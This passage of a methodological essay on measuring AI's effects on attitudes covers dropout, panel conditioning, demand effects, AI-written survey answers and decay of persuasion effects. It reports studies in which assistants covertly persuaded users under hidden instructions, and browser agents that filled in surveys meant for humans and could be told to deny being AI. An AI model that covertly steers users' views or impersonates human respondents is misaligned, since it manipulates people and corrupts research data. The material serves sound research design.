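Suppose people's average trust in AI was 3.0 in January and 3.4 in June, and in June they also rated their January trust, looking back, at 2.8. The ordinary estimate of change is 3.4 − 3.0, or 0.4 points. The then-test estimate is 3.4 − 2.8, or 0.6 points, and the −0.2 difference between the two January ratings is counted as recalibration.

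The weakness of asking people about their past views is that they may misremember them. Vanier and colleagues describe a theory that people work out their past views from their present ones and from how much they expect to have changed. Someone who believes that using AI makes people trust it may therefore remember trusting it less than they actually did. Comparing the AI group with the control group does not remove this bias, because people in the AI group are more likely to expect such a change.

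Schmitt, Pulakos and Lieblein (1984), in *Comparison of Three Techniques to Assess Group-Level Beta and Gamma Change*, tried the then-test on 110 students, who rated a course early in the term and again around the first exam. At the second rating, both the students who had just taken the exam and those who had not yet taken it remembered their early opinion as somewhat better than the one they had given. They may have recalibrated or misremembered, and the then-test cannot distinguish between the two.

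Bedeian and colleagues propose asking people to rate the ideal level of something as well as its actual level. They assume that a changed ideal reflects a change in how people understand the concept or use the scale. This may work for ratings of a workplace, but in a study of values, a changed ideal may be the effect the researchers want to measure.

### Asking people whether they have changed

Researchers can also show people their old answers and ask whether they still agree. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this with 530 people who had written short descriptions in 2023 of how they wanted AI to behave. About 22 months later, 92% agreed or strongly agreed that their description still represented their preferences. Over the same period, the share who used language models daily rose from 5.3% to 32.3%.

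The researchers then invited people to edit their descriptions to match their current preferences, and 46.8% made a change. Their edits averaged 121 characters, about one sentence. Some people only tidied the wording, but others added exceptions or removed instructions. The 92% therefore includes many people who broadly agreed with their old answer but wanted to revise part of it.

The method probably makes preferences look more stable than they are. People may want to seem consistent, and anyone who does nothing keeps their 2023 text word for word. Kirk and colleagues sorted the preferences into 20 topics and found that only one, personalised guidance, had become significantly more common, rising from 42.2% to 49.8% of people. More topics might have changed if everyone had written a new description, but this would partly be because people don't mention the same things each time. A gamma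 change could also go unnoticed. Someone who asked for an "unbiased" AI in 2023 could still agree with the word while meaning something different by it.

A better version would ask people to answer the question again before seeing their old answer, then ask them to explain any difference. Their explanations could help separate changes of mind from random error and changes in how they interpret the question.

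In Talk2AI, Carrillo and colleagues asked people after each session, "How much has this conversation changed your opinion". The answers, from 1 to 100, give the perceived size of a change but not its direction. They didn't ask people to rate their position before the first conversation, so the reported changes can't be checked against a change in ratings. People may also not notice that their answers have changed, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study of moral dilemmas suggests.

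Self-reported change is therefore best used as a supplementary measure. Researchers should ask both groups about it after the main questions, so that the question doesn't prompt people to look for a change before they answer the others.

### When the survey itself changes

The meaning of an answer can also change when researchers alter the survey. If they have to reword a question, they should give a random half of participants the old version and the rest the new one for at least one wave. The difference between the two halves' answers estimates the effect of the new wording.

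Switching from telephone interviews to an online form can also change people's answers, because they may admit more online than to an interviewer. Researchers should keep the same survey mode throughout and record which device people use. If AI users switch from laptops to phones more often than the control group, a layout that works badly on phones could make the two groups' answers differ. Surveying people repeatedly can also change their answers, which is called panel conditioning.

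Events can change what a term means to respondents even if the wording stays the same. Hout and Hastings suspected this of some questions about race after Barack Obama's candidacy. Respondents could take "AI assistant" to mean a chatbot in the first wave and a program that books flights in the last. A short definition in the question would help, although it can't make people forget what they have seen since the first wave. Researchers could also ask a random subset of respondents at each wave what they were thinking of when they answered.

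Using language models to score open answers or chat logs creates another source of drift. If a team scores the January texts in January and the June texts in June, a model update between the two can look like a change in people. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using one model, GPT-5.4, to analyse the descriptions from both years. They also used it to rate the style of AI replies, and repeated runs agreed closely (correlations above 0.88). This agreement shows that the scorer is consistent, but not that its scores are accurate or that the next version would give the same ones.

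A team could keep its scoring constant as follows:

1. Choose a model that will remain available unchanged, preferably one whose files the team can store. Save the exact instructions, settings and code.
2. Before the trial, collect about 300 calibration texts that cover the full range of opinions and writing styles. Have at least two people score each one without seeing the model's scores.
3. Adjust the instructions on one half of these texts, check them on the other half, and then freeze them.
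4. Wait until the last wave is in, then score the texts from all waves together in random order, with dates and group labels removed.
5. Score the calibration texts at the start, middle and end of this run. If the average moves, find the cause and score everything again.
6. Have people score a fresh random sample from each group and wave, and check whether the model's errors differ between them.

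If the model becomes unavailable partway through, the team should rescore every text with the replacement model. Using the calibration texts to adjust the old scores would be too imprecise. Suppose the differences between the two models' scores for the same text have a standard deviation of 0.5 outcome SDs. With 300 calibration texts, the average difference would have a 95% margin of error of 0.057 SD, which is larger than the effect of hidden persuasion.

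Step 6 is necessary because a frozen scorer can still make new errors when the texts change. After months with an assistant, people may write longer and more balanced answers, or copy its phrases, and the scorer could rate their opinions as more moderate when only their style has changed. These errors would affect the AI group more than the control group. If the model's scores differ between the groups but the human scores do not, the researchers should not report the difference as a change in attitude.

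## Dropout, repeated surveying and answers written by AI

Even when survey questions keep their meaning, the results can be misleading if one group stops answering sooner than the other or if participants let an AI assistant answer for them. Participants may also answer differently because they have been surveyed repeatedly or because they have guessed what the researchers hope to find.

### When one group drops out more than the other

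Random assignment makes the groups similar at the start of a trial, but researchers can only compare the people who are still answering at the end. Differential attrition, meaning dropout that differs between the groups, can make it look as if the treatment had an effect. If the loneliest people in one group stop answering, that group's average loneliness falls even though nobody feels less lonely.

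The basic-income trial by Velez and colleagues largely avoided this problem. The final survey reached 81.2% of both the control group and the group with the covertly persuasive assistant, and 81.3% of the group that had the open conversation. Groups with equal response rates can still lose different kinds of people, such as suspicious participants in one and bored participants in another. So the researchers also tested whether 20 characteristics recorded beforehand predicted response differently in each group, and found no sign that they did (p = 0.56).

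The design probably helped, because everyone used the same platform for the same pay and couldn't see the hidden instruction, so no group had much more reason to leave. The researchers also assigned people to groups only after four weeks, when 3,196 of the 4,423 who enrolled were still active enough to qualify. Many of the people most likely to quit had therefore left before they could unbalance the comparison, but the result applies only to fairly persistent users.

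Dropout differed more between groups in the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues. At the end of the two weeks, 263 of the 306 people in the fourteen-day group (86%) answered the survey, compared with 237 of 319 in the one-day group (74%). At the follow-up two weeks later, the figures were 233 (76%) and 209 (66%). A smaller share of the fourteen-day group dropped out even though its break was longer, possibly because its much larger bonus made people feel more committed to the study.

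### How far could dropout have moved the follow-up result?

Lee bounds, which the economist David Lee published in 2009, give the range of effects that differential attrition leaves possible. For the follow-up, the reasoning goes as follows:

1. Assume that assignment to the fourteen-day group made some people more likely to answer and nobody less likely.
2. The 76.1% who answered in that group then consist of 65.5% who would have answered in either group and 10.6% who answered only because of their assignment.
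3. These extra people make up 10.6 / 76.1 = 14% of the group's respondents, or about 33 of the 233.
4. Nobody knows which 33 they are. Removing the 33 loneliest gives the lowest average that the other 200 could have, and removing the 33 least lonely gives the highest.
5. Comparing each of these averages with the one-day group gives the two bounds.

If loneliness scores follow a normal distribution, removing a share *p* from one end moves the average of the rest by

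shift in SD = φ(*z*) / (1 − *p*)

where *z* is the cut-off point and φ(*z*) is the height of the normal curve there. With *p* = 0.14, *z* is 1.08 and the shift is 0.222 / 0.860 = 0.26 SD. The reported effect at follow-up was a fall of 0.16 SD, so the bounds run from a fall of 0.42 SD to a rise of about 0.10 SD. Dropout alone could therefore account for the whole effect.

That is the worst case, since it assumes the extra respondents are exactly the loneliest or the least lonely people in the group. Adjusting for people's loneliness before the trial narrows the range. If loneliness before the trial and at follow-up correlated at 0.80, the spread remaining after adjustment would be √(1 − 0.80²) = 0.60 SD, and trimming could move the average by only 0.60 × 0.26 = 0.16 SD. The bounds would then run from a fall of 0.32 SD to almost zero. Sampling error, with a standard error of about 0.07 SD,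 would widen the range again.

The assumption in step 1 may also be wrong. Someone who gave in and opened ChatGPT on day three might have left the study out of embarrassment, but would have finished the one-day version. If that happened often, the true range is wider than the bounds. Even when the assumption holds, the bounds describe only people who would have answered in either group.

Zhao and colleagues did check for attrition. Their main model uses full-information maximum likelihood, which includes people with incomplete answers instead of dropping them. They also calculated a weighted estimate of the effects at the end of the break, which was similar in size and direction to their main result. The main text doesn't include a weighted estimate for the follow-up or bounds for either survey, and the full attrition analyses are in a supplement. The lasting fall in loneliness is plausible,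 but the finding depends on the extra respondents not being unusual, and they may well have been if people who had enjoyed their break were keener to report on it.

Small effects are even more vulnerable to differences in response rates. The basic-income trial had equal response rates, so there was nothing to trim. But if 82% of one group and 81% of another had answered, trimming could have moved the average by 0.03 SD before adjustment for earlier answers, which is about the size of the effect of eight weeks of hidden persuasion.

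### Weighting and its limits

Weighting makes the people who answered stand in for similar people who did not. Researchers estimate each person's probability of answering from data collected at the start, such as age, AI use and first answers, and weight each respondent by one divided by that probability. If 50% of heavy users and 80% of light users respond, each heavy user who responded counts as 2 people and each light user as 1.25, which restores the original mix of heavy and light users.

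Weighting works only if the people who left would have answered like the people who stayed with the same recorded characteristics. Suppose two heavy users start out equally lonely, and one grows lonelier in the second week and stops opening the surveys. Weighting uses the other's answers to represent both, so the results miss the increase in loneliness. Full-information maximum likelihood makes a similar assumption, although it can also use answers that people gave partway through the study. Respondents who were very unlikely to answer are a further problem, because weighting counts someone with a 5% chance of answering as 20 people.

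Researchers should therefore report weighted estimates and Lee bounds together, and put most of their effort into preventing dropout. They can pay participants for completing surveys whether or not they follow the study's rules, and keep surveying those who break them. They can also pick a random sample of the people who stop answering and offer them much more money for one short final survey. If most of them accept, researchers can measure directly how much the people who dropped out differ from those who stayed.

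### Does answering surveys change people's answers?

Panel conditioning might make people think harder about a topic, or only make them better at completing surveys. Pennay, Slamowicz and Lavrakas (2024), in *Investigating the effects of panel conditioning on the measurement of attitudes*, describe a theory that surveys prompt people to discuss and read about the topics covered, which settles their attitudes and makes their answers more consistent. They found no clear evidence of this in four waves of an Australian panel. Across 33 questions, answers became less consistent almost as often as they became more consistent. Socially desirable answers became slightly more common, although the researchers had expected people to become franker. The study had no randomised comparison, so events in Australia could also have affected these trends.

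The best experimental evidence on whether frequent surveying changes people's answers comes from a German panel. In *Experimental Evidence on Panel Conditioning Effects when Increasing the Surveying Frequency*, Cornesse, Blom and colleagues (2023) randomly chose 5,598 panel members and invited them to 16 extra weekly surveys about the COVID-19 pandemic. Another 799 members continued with one survey every two months. The groups differed significantly in 21 of 112 later comparisons, but only five differences remained significant after correcting for multiple tests and adjusting for personal characteristics.

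Four of those five concerned COVID-19, and they went in different directions. People who had taken the weekly surveys felt less personally threatened by the disease (0.81 points lower on an 11-point scale) but reported more general concern about it. None of the 61 comparisons on unrelated topics, such as climate change and data protection, was statistically significant after the correction.

Cornesse and colleagues call conditioning a minor issue, which is fair for a general-purpose panel, but a trial of AI and attitudes needs more caution. Their smaller group had 799 people, so even if everyone answered, a difference had to reach about 0.13 SD to remain significant after the correction, which is four times the effect of hidden persuasion. Even the newest participants had already received ten regular survey invitations, so the experiment shows the effect of extra surveys, not of a first one.

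Comparisons between new and experienced respondents suggest that repeated surveying changes knowledge more readily than opinion. *Relating Question Type to Panel Conditioning* compared 981 experienced respondents with 2,809 new ones on nine questions, and found differences only on questions that tested knowledge. In *Panel conditioning in difficult attitudinal questions*, Binswanger, Schunk and Toepoel (2013) found that new respondents said "don't know" more often, but that experience had no systematic effect on the preferences people expressed. Repeated surveying can also change behaviour. Cornesse and colleagues describe a study in which unemployed members of an employment panel joined more government job programmes than similar people outside it, according to official records.

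If both groups in a trial answer the same surveys, the effects of repeated surveying mostly cancel out when the groups are compared, unless the surveys change how people use the assistant. For example, a monthly question about basic income might prompt participants to look the policy up. People in the AI group would ask the assistant and get its view, while people in the control group would read a newspaper. The trial would then overstate the assistant's effect on users who aren't surveyed.

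A refreshment sample, a group recruited partway through in the same way as the original participants, can help detect conditioning. Researchers compare the new group's first answers with the answers of people who have taken part from the start. A difference may reflect conditioning, but it may also reflect dropout, because the original group has lost its less willing members and the new group hasn't yet. Without new recruits, researchers can only compare people who have completed different numbers of waves, as *The AUTNES Online Panel Study 2017–2024* does for an Austrian panel with up to 23 waves. This comparison is weaker still, since people who complete 23 surveys are probably unusual to begin with.

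Randomly skipped waves are better suited to a trial. A random half of each group answers every month, and the other half answers only at the start and the end. If the AI group differs from the control group by 0.10 SD among people surveyed monthly but by 0.04 SD among the rest, monthly surveys may have added 0.06 SD to the assistant's apparent effect. However, a trial that estimates its main effect to within 0.05 SD can estimate this difference between the two halves only to within 0.10 SD.

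Even the first survey can affect the result, because people may want to seem consistent with their earlier answers. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, repeated six political experiments in three samples, with 13,163 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to answer a question on the topic either only after the experimental message or both before and after it. Asking beforehand reduced the measured effect in 16 of the 18 comparisons, typically by about a fifth. The researchers still recommend asking first in most studies, because the gain in precision usually outweighs this bias. They asked both questions in one sitting, so the bias may be smaller when surveys are months apart and people are less likely to remember their earlier answers.

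### Answers that fit the hypothesis

Participants who guess that a study expects AI to change them may report a change to be helpful, or deny one to show their independence. Researchers can't detect these demand effects from survey totals alone. *Observational Equivalence in Explaining Attitude Change* makes this point about white Americans' views of Black Americans, where genuine change and a wish to give acceptable answers would produce the same totals.

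Demand effects in ordinary survey experiments seem to be small. In experiments with more than 12,000 people, the political scientists Jonathan Mummolo and Erik Peterson (2019) told some participants what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to give the expected answers did not consistently change them. The economists Jonathan de Quidt, Johannes Haushofer and Christopher Roth (2018) hinted to participants in 11 standard tasks that they wanted a higher or lower answer, and used the responses to estimate bounds on demand effects. These bounds averaged 0.13 SD, which is small compared with the effect of an openly persuasive conversation but larger than most effects that a trial of everyday AI use is likely to find.

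People who give up AI for two weeks also have far more time to work out the hypothesis than people who take a ten-minute survey. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the control group gave up AI for one day, which helps because participants could not easily tell which group was the control. But two weeks is still more noticeable than a day, and people may feel that so much effort should have made a difference.

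The fourteen-day group reported lower use of AI at the follow-up, but in the ChatGPT records that 326 participants shared, the difference in time between the groups was not significant (p = 0.80). The records cover only one assistant and give imprecise estimates, so they don't show that anyone exaggerated. The discrepancy is still a reason not to base a claim of lasting change on self-reports alone.

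Researchers can make the hypothesis harder to guess by separating the survey from the assistant. A different organisation can send the questions under its own name, at times unrelated to when people use the assistant, provided that the consent form explains that researchers will link the answers to that use. Researchers can also disguise the outcome they are measuring. Velez and colleagues placed their weekly question about basic income among questions on other policies, but the disguise was incomplete because they had told participants that they might encounter persuasive information.

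To measure any remaining demand effects, researchers can use the method of hints. At the last wave, they tell a random tenth of each group that the researchers expect AI users to have become more favourable to the policy, and another random tenth that they expect AI users to have become less favourable. If the two sets of answers barely differ, demand effects are unlikely to explain the main result. The main analysis should leave out both tenths.

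### Answers written by AI

Some participants now let a chatbot write their answers. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in the summer of 2025 on Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, two marketplaces where people take surveys for pay. They flagged participants who both copied survey text and pasted in text from elsewhere, who pasted something into every open question, or who admitted to using AI. In the same five-minute survey, they flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Mechanical Turk.

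Both figures are rough. The Prolific group had 50 people, so 8% means four of them, and the true share could be between about 2% and 19%. The researchers also could not confirm who had used AI. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants shared closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts. Still, the gap between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance.

The flagged participants also differed from the rest on six of nine multiple-choice opinion questions. For instance, they were more comfortable with drones capturing their image in a bedroom. But the comparison is largely between two platforms, since 41 of the 46 flagged participants came from Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others came from Prolific. The differences therefore don't show that the chatbot's opinions had replaced the participants' own. The flagged group also did worse on a reading check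 that chatbots pass easily, with 67% correct against 91%. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest at random.

AI agents can also complete whole surveys. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents that operate a web browser. When the survey asked for human answers only, Claude and Gemini refused in all 30 of their attempts, while Perplexity finished seven of its 30. The agents that finished surveys nearly always said they were AI when asked. This isn't a reliable safeguard, because a participant can instruct an agent to lie, and agents have improved since then. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) warns that attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box, may no longer distinguish people from machines. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted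 Responses in Online Surveys*, found that text detectors easily catch simple AI use but do little better than chance against agents that imitate a particular person throughout a survey. Using records of how respondents behaved improved detection.

### Why AI-written answers are worst in this field

In most surveys, AI-written answers mainly add noise and some general bias. In a study of AI use, they can imitate the effect that researchers are looking for, because people who use assistants more are probably readier to let one fill in a questionnaire. If nobody's attitude has changed:

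false effect = (share of AI answers in the AI group − share in the control group) × (model's average answer − people's average answer)

Suppose AI writes 10% of the answers in the AI group and 4% in the control group, and the model is 0.60 SD more favourable to a policy than people are. The AI group would then seem 0.06 × 0.60 = 0.036 SD more favourable to the policy even if nobody's attitude had changed. This false effect is about the size of the hidden-persuasion effect. It would grow as people got used to having AI answer for them, which would look like preference drift. It would also appear at every follow-up while they kept doing so, and would therefore look like a lasting change.

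A deactivation trial has the opposite problem. Because their browsers blocked AI assistants, the fourteen-day group would have found it harder than the one-day group to get AI help with surveys during the break.

Deleting suspicious answers can introduce bias. If researchers remove 10% of the AI group and 4% of the control group, they create differential attrition, which by the trimming formula could shift the comparison by up to 0.13 SD, more than three times the bias they set out to remove. They should report results with and without the flagged answers, and try to prevent AI-written answers in the first place.

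| Safeguard | What it does well | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Verified panel, such as voters with single-use codes | Keeps out invented people and duplicate accounts | A real participant who uses a chatbot |
| Request not to use AI, and a question about it afterwards | Costs almost nothing; deters some agents | People who lie; all of Xu and Malkin's Prolific participants denied using AI, including those flagged |
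| Keystroke and paste records | Reveal pasted text and answers that appear without typing | Multiple-choice answers, retyped text, agents that imitate typing |
| Blocking copy and paste | Removes the easiest route | On Mechanical Turk, at least 27% may still have used AI, and 29% gave useless answers |
| Supervised or spoken interview | Makes it hard to hand over the whole survey | Small samples, because of the cost; people may be less frank with an interviewer |

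Velez and colleagues used the first of these safeguards. They emailed registered voters listed in official files and gave each invitation its own code, which makes fake participants unlikely. Zhao and colleagues recruited through Prolific, where the evidence suggests the problem is modest.

Paste records are worth collecting with participants' consent, but they don't help with most attitude questions, which participants answer with a click. Researchers can add one or two open questions to each wave to test for answers written by AI. Xu and Malkin asked people whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 flagged participants named a scientist, compared with one of the others. Such questions will stop working once agents learn to answer them casually, so researchers should change them between waves.

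For the main outcome, the most convincing check is to interview a random subset of both groups by video or in person, selected independently of who was assigned to use AI. If the AI group is more favourable to a policy than the control group online but not in the interviews, either AI wrote some of the online answers or people spoke less frankly to an interviewer. Questions about everyday facts from before the trial can serve as negative controls and help to tell these explanations apart, because people have little reason to be evasive about such facts, but a chatbot filling in the survey would have to invent them.

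## Measuring how long an effect lasts

A trial can keep its participants and get honest answers from them, yet still not show whether an effect lasts, because that depends on when researchers ask. The persistence of an effect is the difference that remains between the randomised groups at a set time after the exposure ends:

persistence at week k = exposed group's average at week k − comparison group's average at week k

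To compare studies, researchers can divide the effect at follow-up by the effect at the end of the exposure, which gives the share retained. Both figures should come from the same people. Suppose a conversation moves all participants by 10 points on average, but moves those who later answer the follow-up by 13. If the effect in this smaller group is 6.5 points at follow-up, they have kept 50% of it. Dividing by the 10-point average for all participants would wrongly give 65%.

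### Why the exposure has to end first

While people are still using an assistant, new conversations can replace effects that have faded, so a steady difference between the groups does not show that any one change has lasted.

Measurements taken with and without an assistant can show opposite effects. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), people judged true and false information over four weeks, with and without help from a chatbot. The chatbot kept correcting their misperceptions during the conversations, but their accuracy on new items, which they judged alone later in the same session, fell from week to week.

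Ending access to one tool may not end a user's exposure to AI. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) describes a trial of a healthcare chatbot whose link expired after each patient's visit. Three to six months later, patients who had been given access used outpatient care as often as those who had not, but a marginally significant effect on medical testing remained. The effect may have lasted because the chatbot changed what patients ask doctors for, or because patients went on to consult other AI tools. Researchers need records of later AI use to distinguish these explanations. In a trial of everyday AI use, they could also have both groups stop using assistants for the same few weeks before the follow-up.

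### Why losing significance does not prove decay

An effect can be statistically significant straight after a conversation and not significant a week later without having shrunk. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, randomly assigned 2,877 US adults to a conversation with GPT-4o or to no conversation. In about six exchanges, the chatbot argued for transgender rights in terms of the person's own moral values. The researchers conclude that the gains had diminished substantially a week later. Their estimates, after adjustment for dropout, were as follows, with standard errors in brackets:

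| Outcome | Straight after | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes to transgender rights | 0.088 SD (0.033) | 0.087 SD (0.055) |
| Intention to act in support | 0.231 SD (0.039) | 0.043 SD (0.064) |
| Warmth towards transgender people, 0 to 100 | 3.9 points (0.8) | 1.7 points (1.4) |

The estimated effect on attitudes hardly changed. It lost significance because only 1,155 people answered the second survey, making the estimate less precise. To show decay, researchers have to test the difference between the two effects. The effect on intentions fell by 0.188 SD. Even if the errors at the two waves were independent, the standard error of that drop would be only about 0.075 SD, so the effect probably did fade. For attitudes, we can't tell from this study whether the effect lasted.

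Failing to detect decay does not show that an effect lasted in full. Mahjabin and Baten (2026), in *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue*, had 400 people talk to a chatbot, either about recognising the limits of their own knowledge or about something unrelated. The humility conversations raised self-rated humility by 0.187 points on a seven-point scale, and the estimate was the same 14 days later. But the confidence interval for the difference between the two estimates runs from −0.092 to 0.091 points, so people could have lost about half of the gain. Participants in the humility conversations had also learned why humility is useful, and two weeks later they may still have known which answers sounded humble.

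*Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis from the University of Waterloo, illustrates both problems. In the study, 632 Americans either discussed legal kidney sales with GPT-3.5, which argued in favour, or wrote a paragraph about their own view. The difference between the groups was 0.42 SD immediately afterwards, 0.26 SD at one week, 0.14 SD at seven weeks and 0.13 SD at 18 weeks. The last two differences were not significant, but neither was the test of whether the difference had changed over time (p = 0.74).

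Sheen concludes that attitude change persisted at 18 weeks because the people who had talked to the chatbot were still more favourable than before the conversation (p = 0.012). That comparison is within one group, and the difference between groups was not significant (p = 0.15). The between-group test statistic implies a difference nearer 0.18 SD than the reported 0.13, which would give a confidence interval of about −0.06 to 0.42 SD. The effect could therefore have disappeared by 18 weeks or persisted in full.

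### What longer and larger follow-ups found

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) provided the first major evidence that a conversation with AI can have a lasting effect. About 760 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then either argued against that evidence or discussed something neutral. The arguments reduced belief by 16.8 points more than the neutral conversation did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Belief did not change significantly between the end of the conversation and follow-ups ten days and two months later. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points, with a confidence interval of a little over two points either side. Even if the 14% of participants missing from the follow-up had returned to their original belief, the effect would have been 12.7 points.

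The immediate effect has replicated well. In a second study and a further sample, Costello and colleagues found reductions of 12.3 and 11.0 points. In a review cited by Velez and colleagues, the average effect across nine trials was 0.45 SD. There is less evidence that the effect lasts two months, because that finding comes only from the first study.

Changes in political attitudes fade faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had UK adults discuss political issues with models instructed to persuade them. One month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained.

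*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) has the longest follow-up. The study compared frontier models with human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. In September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, 2,782 participants rated the policies again. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9). The researchers had not pre-registered the follow-up, but participants returned at similar rates whether they had talked with AI or a human.

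In a separate experiment, the researchers asked people to donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised donations by an average of 21 pence compared with a neutral conversation. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants a new bonus and found that the earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave.

| Study | Outcome | Conversation | Follow-up | Effect at first → later |
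|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costello and colleagues | Belief in a conspiracy theory | 8 minutes | 2 months | 16.8 points → no detectable change |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Political attitudes | 9 minutes | 1 month | About 10 points → about 4 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Policy attitudes | 14 minutes | 5 to 10 months | 12.9 points → 1.9 |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Donations | 10 minutes | 4.5 months | 21 pence → not detectable |
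| Crabtree and colleagues | Attitudes to transgender rights | 6 exchanges | 1 week | 0.09 SD → 0.09 SD, imprecise |
| Mahjabin and Baten | Self-rated humility | Guided dialogue | 2 weeks | 0.19 points → 0.19, imprecise |
| Sheen | Attitude to kidney sales | 4 minutes | 18 weeks | 0.42 SD → 0.13 to 0.18 SD, imprecise |

### Why some effects might last longer

How long an effect lasts may depend on the type of outcome. The most convincing case of persistence is a change in a factual belief, which the AI challenged by responding to the person's own evidence. Someone who learns that their main piece of evidence was false has lost a reason to believe, and may not come across a new one. A change in a policy view is easier to reverse because people keep hearing arguments from both sides. But these studies also differ in participants, models and timing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

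The length of the conversation doesn't explain the pattern. The conspiracy conversations were shorter than the nine-minute conversations about UK policies, but their effect lasted better over two months than the effect of the policy conversations did over one. In the humility study, people who talked for longer did not change more. However, none of these studies randomised the length, so a longer conversation on the same subject might still have a more lasting effect.

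The studies also didn't test whether reminders make a change last. Crabtree and colleagues suggest that people may need reinforcement to sustain a change, but none of them gave a randomly chosen half of participants a second conversation on the same subject. Some participants were probably reminded anyway. At one week, Sheen asked the chatbot group, but not the comparison group, whether the AI had surprised them, told the truth or tried to manipulate them. These questions could have reminded them of the arguments before the later surveys.

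Sheen randomised the style of argument. At seven weeks, the change since before the conversation was 0.22 SD for stories, 0.19 for arguments about the general good, 0.18 for emotional appeals and 0.14 for arguments about duty. Sheen reports that only stories still had a significant effect, but the differences between styles are tiny, and a direct test found no sign that the amount of change depended on the style (p = 0.77).

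Psychologists have long argued that attitudes last longer when people think hard about the arguments. Sheen credits conversation with encouraging this kind of thought, but did not include a group that read the same arguments without a conversation. People with more vivid memories of the chat had changed slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but the accuracy of their memories made no difference. Hackenburg and colleagues thought AI's effects might fade faster than those of human persuaders, because its long, rapid messages leave less time for critical thought. They found that AI retained 14% of its effect and the human persuaders 5%. This is only weak evidence against their idea, since both confidence intervals extend up to about a quarter of the original effect.

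### Fitting a decay curve

The social-media test by Velez and colleagues shows how little two measurements reveal about the rate of decay. The effect of the favourable assistant, compared with a balanced one, was 0.168 SD at first and 0.101 SD three weeks later. If the same share disappears every week, the effect decays exponentially:

effect after t weeks = first effect × rᵗ

Here r is weekly retention, the share of the effect that remains after a week. It is the cube root of 0.101 / 0.168, or 0.844. The half-life, the time an effect takes to halve, is ln(0.5) / ln(0.844), or about four weeks.

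But suppose 0.100 SD of the effect is permanent and the other 0.068 SD halves every three and a half days. After three weeks the second part has halved six times, leaving 0.001 SD, so the total is again 0.101 SD. The effect is almost gone after six months under the first curve, but it never falls below 0.100 SD under the second.

The rate is also uncertain. The two estimates had standard errors of 0.037 and 0.040 SD. The 95% confidence interval for the share retained runs from about 17% to just over 100%, after accounting for the many people who answered both times. Even assuming exponential decay, the data are consistent with a half-life of little more than a week or with no decay.

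The researchers asked the same questions in five more surveys. The table compares their estimates with the two curves. The first estimate differs slightly from 0.168 because the researchers put all the surveys on one scale.

| Weeks after the first measurement | Measured effect, SD | Exponential decay | Quick fall to 0.10 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.173 | 0.168 | 0.168 |
| 3 | 0.101 | 0.101 | 0.101 |
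| 5 | 0.062 | 0.072 | 0.100 |
| 6 | 0.067 | 0.061 | 0.100 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.051 | 0.100 |
| 8 | 0.060 | 0.043 | 0.100 |
| 9 | 0.027 | 0.037 | 0.100 |

All five later estimates are within one standard error (about 0.04 SD) of the exponential curve, and all are below 0.10 SD. A permanent effect as large as 0.10 SD therefore looks unlikely, but a slower fall to about 0.05 SD would also fit the estimates. The instruction to favour social media was still active during the first measurement, so some of the initial fall may reflect the end of the exposure.

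The effect on one of the five questions differed from the average. The favourable assistant made people less likely to agree that scientists consider social media harmful, by 0.19 SD at first and by 0.08 to 0.11 SD between the third and eighth weeks. Like the conspiracy result, this suggests that changes in factual beliefs may last longer than changes in evaluations, although one question out of five could also stand out by chance.

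The two studies of UK political attitudes also suggest that decay slows over time. If about 40% of an effect remains after one month and decay continues at that rate, about 0.01% should remain after ten months. Hackenburg and colleagues found 14%, measured mostly after about ten months. The studies used different models and issues, but the gap is very large. Decay could slow if most people return to their old view within weeks while a few keep the new one.

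### How many follow-ups are enough?

If an effect decays exponentially to zero, the curve has two unknowns, the effect's initial size and its rate of decay. If the effect instead levels off above zero, the level at which it settles is a third unknown. Researchers need at least as many measurements as unknowns to fit a curve, and at least one more to test it. They therefore can't test either curve with two measurements. With three they can test decay to zero, but the curve that levels off will usually fit all three exactly. To test both, they need at least four measurements, one at the end of the exposure and three later.

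The timing of the last follow-up matters more than the number of follow-ups. The two curves in the table differ by 0.039 SD after six weeks, 0.078 SD after 12 and 0.097 SD after 24. A study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is about 2.8 times its standard error. In the social-media test, 2,500 respondents gave a standard error of 0.040 SD. At that level of precision per respondent, and if the two curves were known exactly, telling them apart with a single follow-up would take about 20,000 respondents at six weeks, 5,000 at 12 weeks and 3,300 at 24 weeks. Adjusting for people's first answers would reduce these numbers, and uncertainty about the curves would raise them.

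Adding more surveys around the same date improves precision only modestly, because the same people answer each one and many of the chance differences between them carry over. The standard errors that Velez and colleagues report imply that errors in two survey waves correlate at about 0.5. Averaging three late surveys would then cut the standard error by only about 17%, and no number of surveys could cut it by more than about 30%.

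### Can small effects add up?

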